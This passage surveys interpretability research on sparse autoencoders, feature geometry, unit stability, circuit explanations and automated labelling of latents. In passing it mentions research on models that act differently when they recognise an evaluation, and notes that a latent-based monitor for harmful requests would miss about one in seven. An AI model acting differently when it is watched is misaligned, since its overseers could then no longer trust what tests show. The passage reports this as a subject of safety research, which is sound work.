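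These extra latents may leave fewer for other features. An additional latent reduces the average loss by the amount it helps when its feature is present, times how often the feature is present. Another latent for a common curve can therefore reduce the loss more than the first latent for a very rare feature, even if it helps only slightly each time. In a simulation with one common curve and many rarer one-dimensional features, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the curve. Counting its latents would overestimate the number of features it found more than thirtyfold.

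Nobody knows whether this worst case occurs in real dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping the autoencoders, which did not tile the shape. The weekday activations that Engels and colleagues plotted also vary in their distance from the centre, so the worst case may not apply to them.

Real dictionaries do break curves up, though. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour and years. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would act as coordinates for the whole shape, while at the other extreme each latent would cover its own patch. The paper found a mixture it calls dilution, in which many latents cover overlapping parts. For the concept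 of years, most of the dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other.

Identifying which latents belong to the same curve is difficult. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this often fails, because latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Grouping latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude one another worked better. It also revealed a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround.

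### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Goodfire has since built dictionaries designed to find whole subspaces from the start. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group directions into small units called blocks. For each activation, the method keeps only the blocks with the strongest readings. A block with the reading (3, −4) has a strength of 5, and keeping the block means keeping both numbers. The method doesn't use a ReLU, so the numbers can be negative and one block can represent every position on a circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) shows mathematically that this kind of sparsity suits activations that are sums of a few multi-dimensional features.

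The method produced 32,000 blocks when applied to the image model DINOv3. In tests that allowed each block 16 dimensions, blocks rarely used more than about four. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. The number of dimensions alone can't establish this, because a block might also collect several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Images may also be a favourable case for finding multidimensional concepts, since they show objects that vary in angle and position.

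Each curve detector neuron in Inception v1 prefers curves at one orientation, but the method finds a single block that covers all the orientations continuously. Fel and colleagues describe the neurons as fragments of this continuous space. Researchers had already rebuilt the curve detectors by hand as separate neurons, so the continuous description adds to the older one without showing that it was wrong.

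### Linear in a wider sense

These shapes can all be consistent with the idea that models represent things linearly. In a July 2024 update, Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote that the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. The second claim requires only that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature by making its vector longer.

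A circle in a plane can satisfy both requirements. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, with a fixed meaning and a variable strength, and the whole circle can be added to other features. A probe for Tuesday would still find a direction. Olah considers this kind of linearity more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods would need little change if features had several dimensions, but researchers would have to rethink a great deal if features did not add together. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

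The remaining disagreement is whether the circle is one feature or a set of related rays. Olah suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature. A revised version of the paper by Engels and colleagues reports something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues later moved activations along a curve through the seven days and found that the model's answers changed smoothly (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026).

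Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested both results more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a time of day moved the activation around the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The researchers then took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day outside that plane.

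The space between the days doesn't appear to represent uncertainty about which day it is, because prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation along one day's ray towards the centre of the circle, not around the circle towards the other day. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. They formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days alike.

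The smooth steering result depended on the layer. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, changed the model's predictions gradually, but moving it at layer 2 changed them in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change between days. The steps are weaker evidence than the gaps, because they shrank when the researchers excluded the names of the days from the model's possible outputs.

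The weekdays therefore look like seven separate states that lie in the same plane. Seven latents, one for each day, would describe them fairly well, but studying each latent alone would not reveal the calendar order.

If a concept lies on a true curve, ordinary text should produce activations all along it, and moving an activation partway between two values should produce behaviour that fits the value in between. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to this than the weekdays do. It has many more values, its latents overlap, and changing the count changes where the model breaks the line. Gupta and colleagues point out that a concept with only seven values was likely to look discrete, and they have not yet tested one that varies continuously, such as colour.

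## The case that no set of units is the one right set

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues could describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as ten latents or as one curve, and they thought both descriptions were correct. Some researchers similarly think that any network has many equally good sets of units, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. On this view, asking whether the units are really neurons, latents or parameter components is like asking whether a country really consists of provinces or river basins.

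### When a pattern is real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form in *Real Patterns* (1991), an essay about whether beliefs exist, given that nobody will ever find one by inspecting brain cells. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. Someone who has noticed the pattern can make predictions that others can't, or make the same predictions with far less work.

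In one of Dennett's examples, the same process prints several dot pictures of evenly spaced black squares, each with a different amount of random error. If a picture has 900 dots, listing the colour of each takes 900 bits. If the error has flipped 10% of the dots, one can instead state the rule for the squares and list the exceptions, which takes about 422 bits (0.47 per dot) plus a few for the rule. With 25% flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits. With 50% flipped, this saves no bits, so the pattern is gone, even though the same process printed the picture.

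Whether a pattern saves space is a matter of fact, but more than one pattern may save space. One person might describe a noisy picture with a simple rule and many exceptions, and another with a complicated rule and few exceptions. Dennett thought both patterns could be real. He also accepted that two different accounts of what someone believes might predict that person's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct.

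Two dictionaries can describe the same activations in the same number of bits. For the layer that carries colour and shape, one dictionary has six latents, for three colours and three shapes, and the other has nine, one for each combination. If all the combinations are equally common, naming one of the nine takes log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.17. Naming a colour and a shape separately takes log₂ 3 bits each, which adds up to the same total. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so both describe real patterns by Dennett's standard.

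The tie is easy to break. The six directions take less space to write down than the nine, and with ten colours and ten shapes there would be 20 directions instead of 100. Two decompositions can also describe one body of text equally well but not another. If the training text contained no green triangles, the smaller dictionary could still describe one, but the larger dictionary would have no latent for it.

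Dennett's standard also rules out many sets of units. Rebuilding an activation from randomly chosen directions would usually take a great many of them, so a list of such directions would compress very little. Someone can therefore believe that there are many good sets of units and still think that most possible sets are worthless.

### Splitting and absorption

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The paper argues that dictionaries of different sizes do not converge on such a set.

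Feature splitting was an early sign that no set of units is the one right set. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary, while a larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting may be harmless, since coarse and fine dictionaries can both be accurate, just as maps of provinces and districts can.

Absorption, which Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to reduce, is more troublesome because it makes labels wrong. It happens when a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial L and one for lions,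 each at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum would have an activation of √2 (about 1.41) and therefore a smaller L1 penalty. In a TopK dictionary, using one latent instead of two also leaves room for another to be active.

Training therefore favours a "lion" latent that includes the initial L, and the general latent does not activate on that word. Someone who read the general latent's strongest examples would label it "words starting with L" and have no reason to suspect that it misses "lion". The same arithmetic explains why the sparsity penalty favours the nine colour-and-shape latents.

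### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller one lacked that information, and they call the latent novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had, so they replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary with it.

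Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. Latents whose best match scored below 0.7 were usually novel. One of these, in the dictionary of 1,536 latents, responded to the phrase "make sure". No latent in the dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it above roughly 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, squared error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

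Such small dictionaries predictably leave things out, and Templeton and colleagues said the same of one with 34 million latents. The result matters more for how people interpret feature splitting. Larger dictionaries do more than divide up what smaller ones contain, so dictionaries of different sizes can't be treated as showing the same features at different levels of detail.

Leask and colleagues then tested whether latents are atomic by training a second, "meta" dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta dictionary had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for "Einstein" divided into parts for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. "Rugby" divided into parts including sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model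 picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the parts found for Einstein would fit any famous German scientist. A network with a dedicated Einstein feature might still place its direction close to those for Germany and science, because the same next words are often likely after all three. The division would then show which directions are near the Einstein feature's, not what the feature is made of. To decide between these readings, we need to know whether later layers use the whole direction or respond to each part separately, which we can't learn from a dictionary's directions alone.

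### Changing only the random start

Two dictionaries of the same size can also disagree. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

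Dictionaries with about 32,000 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to pick out the texts that made the latent fire, and the other dictionary had no similar latent. A single dictionary therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another training run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of the features a model uses.

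An overall percentage gives a rare, trivial latent as much weight as an important one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent would reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

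Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to trivial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Two researchers with different dictionaries would therefore disagree much less about what matters to the model than a count of shared latents suggests.

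### Unstable latents in a stable space

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of the unstable latents together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Their small artificial example shows how this can happen. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. Dictionaries with different random starts recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. Features that lie along curves or surfaces would produce the same kind of disagreement.

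The match with GPT-2 is looser. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the residual stream, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two runs can easily overlap in a region that large. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

In the artificial example, the plane contained exactly 20 features by design, but the dictionaries still differed. So when two dictionaries of a language model differ, the model may still have definite features that the method can't find.

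Researchers can also make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and about as accurate. Longer training also reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. With the older L1 penalty, 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

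Consistency alone is weak evidence that a method has found the real units, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Singular value decomposition gives the same answer on every run, even for the toy network in which it can't find all five features. Still, recurring latents do seem to depend on something the network learned, because a much smaller share of latents recurred across dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights.

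### Crowded latents recur more often

Training dozens of dictionaries to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70m and measured six properties of each latent, such as how often it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Using these properties, they could rank a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one with probability 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

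The best single predictor, at 0.816, was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Firing frequency alone scored 0.610. Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable. They had expected them to be less stable, on the assumption that there would be many ways to place the directions in a crowded region.

The matches for crowded latents did not arise by chance from the many nearby directions in the other dictionary. When the researchers compared when the latents fire, matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had almost none. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run represents with many latents. In the artificial plane, however, crowding caused the disagreement, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

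Their experiments also show that stability depends heavily on the researcher's settings. About 64% of latents were stable when the dictionary used 64 latents per token, and 56% when it used 128. With 256, only about 3% were stable, and most latents hardly ever fired. A researcher who tried only the last setting might have concluded that dictionaries find nothing repeatable in this model.

### Units that recur in other networks

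A unit that recurs in separately trained networks is better evidence than one that recurs in two dictionaries trained on the same activations, because those dictionaries share whatever is peculiar to that network. The Arabic-script latent did recur in separately trained networks. Lim and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found similar spaces of latents in different language models, especially in the middle layers.

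Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts. Each network compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair spread their shared features over their neurons differently, so nearly every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Latents from autoencoders matched much better than neurons in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. They matched worse in the smallest networks, which had fewer features in common.

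Neurons in different networks match poorly because they can mix the same features differently. Suppose a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and the closest neuron in the other network mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent all the same features.

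Here the features are more than a convenient description, because the two networks share them. However, the researchers built these networks to have superposition, and defenders of neurons deny that real MLP layers have much of it. Longon and colleagues did find similar improvements in the deep layers of image networks. Someone who believes in many good sets of units could reply that the networks share these features because they learned from the same data and researchers divided them up with the same method. That wouldn't rule out other sets of units that the networks share equally well.

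### Eighty-five circuits for one function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has a single explanation at the level of circuits. They used networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either input but not both", or as "the first input but not the second, or the second but not the first".

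The researchers tried every way of removing neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test inputs. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. The gate depends on the threshold above which the neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

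Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single right set of units. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for places where each step might occur. They found 159 placements, including some for each algorithm, in which changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one explanation. But the number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four functions. A language model has to compute many things, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than these small networks do. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten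 zeros from ones.

Different circuits can all be real if the network contains several working copies of the same mechanism, and some of the 85 circuits may just be others with an idle connection added. Redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations, but the rules of the experiment partly can. They allowed only logic gates, so a researcher had to call the adding neuron either OR or AND. "It adds its inputs" would be a better description, and it would also predict the neuron's output for inputs other than 0 and 1.

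Méloux and colleagues see two reasonable responses. One is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which start from different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The other is to require more of an explanation, such as that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

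### Research that does not wait for the right units

Several leading groups now choose their methods by usefulness, more for practical reasons than philosophical ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given dictionaries lower priority after simpler methods outperformed them. In December 2025, the team announced a broader move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI.

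In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives the example of research on how models act when they recognise an evaluation. He says the field's long effort to understand networks almost completely was no use for this. Researchers succeeded by running the model on a single pair of prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other, a method that requires no theory of what the network's units are.

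Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences instead of a list of units. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, taught the company a lot but produced complex outputs that still needed interpreting. A sentence can combine ideas in ways nobody listed in advance, so the description is not limited to a weighted sum of a sparse autoencoder's latents.

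The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. To prevent gibberish, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of text, after which the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After the full training, they explain 60–80%.

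In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between them to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the new line then usually ended with "mouse" or "house".

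The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who is not in the text. One reason is that the training reward does little to discourage such errors, since naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may still lead the second model to nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm important findings by other means. A description in English also divides an activation into concepts that people have words for, whether or not the network divides it that way.

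Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. It also favours research that describes models at several levels of abstraction.

### Whether usefulness is evidence of reality

These decisions provide little evidence about whether networks have definite units. A team can drop a question because it is hard or slow to yield useful results, even if it has an answer. A method's failure on a practical task also doesn't show that its units are unreal. Dictionaries could perform worse than simpler classifiers, for the reason Peng and colleagues give, even if every latent matched a feature.

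A vector can also be useful for changing a model's behaviour without being one of the network's units. For example, the difference between two prompts' activations can change behaviour reliably while mixing together a dozen features.

Prediction is the exception, because on Dennett's account it is part of what makes a pattern real. A successful prediction counts most when nobody designed the units to make it. For example, a dictionary trained only to reconstruct a model's activations on web text was not trained to predict how an edit will change the model's output, or how the model will respond to a jailbreak. If it predicts these well anyway, it has probably captured something about how the network works. It is then a better account of the network than a rival dictionary that fails on the same new cases, whatever purpose the researchers had in mind. If the rival predicts them equally well,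 there may be no further fact about which dictionary is right.

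## Whether a feature's label describes what it does

Before testing whether a unit helps predict what a network does, researchers have to say what the unit stands for. Most units get a short label, such as "days of the week". That label is a prediction that the unit will fire on text about days of the week and not on other text.

### How researchers make and score labels

Most current methods descend from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 texts that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of some test passages. This step is called simulation, and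 the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 4, 4 and 0, the score is 0.58.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Half of the test passages contained the neuron's strongest activations and half were random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the same mixture for latents, because a small random sample would probably contain strong activations of only the most common latents.

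Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less. One model writes a label from 40 short passages on which the latent fires, and another model judges the label. In detection, the judge uses the label to pick out which of several passages made the latent fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge uses the label to check whether the latent fired on those tokens. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the labels, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.59.

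A more elaborate labelling method doesn't necessarily score higher. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an AI agent only matched this standard method, and human experts with a full set of tools did worse than both. Perhaps the standard labels are already about as good as short labels can be, but the scores may also measure something other than the quality of a label.

### High scores from poor labels

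Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that it is possible to score very well on some of these tests without looking at the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring units, stores fuzzing results for latents from GPT-2. In these tests, most passages on which the latent fired were cropped to put its strongest token in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got 97.9% right, averaged over firing and silent passages, while the language models that read the labels got 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and found no clear sign that the models had used this shortcut. The models' scores may still rank latents in roughly the right order, but a score of 84% on this test is not by itself evidence of a good label.

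Labels do contain information about their latents. When Chen cut passages at random points instead, one judge's simulated activations correlated with the real ones at 0.33, but at only 0.01 when the labels were shuffled among the latents.

The mixture of test passages can also make a label look more accurate than it is. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't, but in ordinary text a latent is silent nearly all the time. Suppose a latent fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and its label correctly predicts 95% of the firings but wrongly predicts firing on 5% of the other passages. The label would be 95% accurate on the balanced test, but in ordinary text the latent would fire on only about 2% of the passages where the label predicts it.

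| | Balanced test of 200 passages | 100,000 ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages on which the unit fires | 100 | 100 |
| Firings the label predicts | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 5 | 4,995 |
| Share of predicted firings that are right | 95% | 1.9% |

When the unit fires, the label is still a good guide to the passage, since 95% of the firings match it. But the unit doesn't fire on most passages that fit the label, because the label describes a much broader category than the unit detects. It fits 5,090 passages, about 51 times as many as the unit fires on.

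A test with 100 silent passages is also too small to show whether a label's false alarm rate is low enough. A rate of 0.1% would make about half of the predicted firings in this example wrong, but 100 silent passages would have a 90% chance of containing no false alarms.

Looking for false alarms where they are likely is more efficient. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, among the best scores in the collection. They had a language model write phrases that matched each label, and collected other phrases that made the neuron fire. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the matching phrases, and only 50% of the phrases that made them fire matched the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one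 about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

### Weak activations and unfamiliar text

A label written from a unit's strongest activations often doesn't fit its weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were good at excluding passages where the latent didn't fire but missed many where it fired weakly. Labels written from a sample of all the activations missed fewer, but some were too vague to be useful. If weak activations hardly affect the model, as Goodfire's tests on one model's neurons suggest, the narrower label from the strongest activations is better, as long as nobody reads it as a complete description.

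Labels can also change with the text that researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an older Google language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences began with the date of an event, and in novels they described someone taking out an object. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear label. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

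They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which means the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for BERT's units, in 82% of those for random directions, and in 14% of sets of random sentences. The result doesn't count against MLP neurons, because the units were single entries of BERT's final output vector, which researchers no longer expect to be meaningful. But it does show that a shared pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

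### Latents that stay silent

A label can be misleading even if it describes every passage on which a latent fires, because the latent may not fire on other passages that fit the label equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share that made the latent fire, which they call the latent's sensitivity.

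In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged that 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

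Only about 6% of the well-labeled latents failed on half or more of the passages, which is fairly reassuring. But Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 examples in two million tokens and that still fired on shortened passages. These conditions excluded about four fifths of their sample, which might well have included a latent for a rare and dangerous kind of request.

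Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption may partly explain this, since larger dictionaries have more specific latents. At a sensitivity of 0.86, a monitor that relied on one latent to detect harmful requests would miss about one in seven, even if every request it flagged fit the label.

### Labels for the most active latents

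An average score for a whole dictionary, like a count of shared latents, gives every latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this hides problems where they matter most. They start from an ideal they call an atomic interpretable unit basis, in which latents and concepts correspond one to one, so latents can serve as the smallest parts of an explanation. The latents must not duplicate one another, mix concepts or go unused, and together they must cover everything the layer represents. Only a few should be active at once, so that a person can follow the explanation.

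Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance, the average share of a dictionary's total activation that a latent supplies. To test a latent's label, they gave a judge three passages on which the latent's activation was low, medium and high, and asked it to order them by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven dictionary designs didn't show it. In BatchTopK, a common design, it was 5.9 percentage points.

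In the typical dictionary, the dominant latents also had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, meaning other latents that write in almost the same direction. Some duplicates perform the same function in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57, but they fired together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to the model's activations, the effects on the output were nearly the same, although anyone who read the two labels would have thought the latents had separate functions.

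### What counts as one concept

Those two latents can count as one concept or two, depending on whether we look at what triggers them or at what they add. The same choice affects how many concepts a single unit represents. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on text about violins and guitars and weakly on computer code that handles text, and it makes the word "string" more likely whenever it fires.

| What one counts | Groups | Concepts |
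|---|---|---|
| Strong triggers, grouped broadly | string instruments | 1 |
| Strong triggers, grouped narrowly | violins; guitars | 2 |
| All triggers, grouped broadly | string instruments; code | 2 |
| Effect on the output | the word "string" | 1 |

Two researchers could agree on every fact about this neuron and still disagree about whether it is monosemantic. The same problem arises with a real latent that Paulo and colleagues found, which makes words about reputation more likely but is activated by text that has no simple description. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job also depends on choices like these, so it can't be compared directly with a score for latents.

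*NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's activations into groups and labels each one, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also allows one unit several descriptions. Automatic grouping is consistent, but someone still has to choose how different two passages must be before the software separates them, and the number of labels depends on that choice. There may be no correct setting. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that many everyday categories have no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and measures interpretability by asking people instead.

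### Asking people to compare neurons and dictionaries

The largest such comparison of neurons with dictionary units used image networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images also activated it, so guessing would be right half the time.

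| Network | Contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The last two experiments used contrasting images of similar subjects because people could otherwise succeed by noticing, for instance, that the right answer was not a monkey.

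People therefore found the dictionary units more coherent, although they also did well on neurons. Some of the difference probably comes from how Colin and colleagues built the dictionaries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions in the layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to dogs' faces from every angle, that direction could pick out the faces seen from the front. The resulting images would look more alike, even though the neuron didn't respond to unrelated things. The dictionaries also came from an older method than sparse autoencoders. The experiments didn't test weak activations, because the images used to illustrate each unit all activated it strongly.

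For language models, Paulo and colleagues found that labels for latents scored well above labels for neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token. Those scores came from balanced tests of what triggers a unit, so they don't settle the matter either.

### A score that both sides could use

Defenders of neurons and defenders of dictionaries could compare results if they scored every unit in the same way. The score would be how much better a judge predicts a unit's activations on fresh text with the right label, of fixed length, than without it. Chen recommends measuring this improvement against both the best rule that ignores labels and shuffled labels. Random directions from the same model should also be labeled and scored in the same way.

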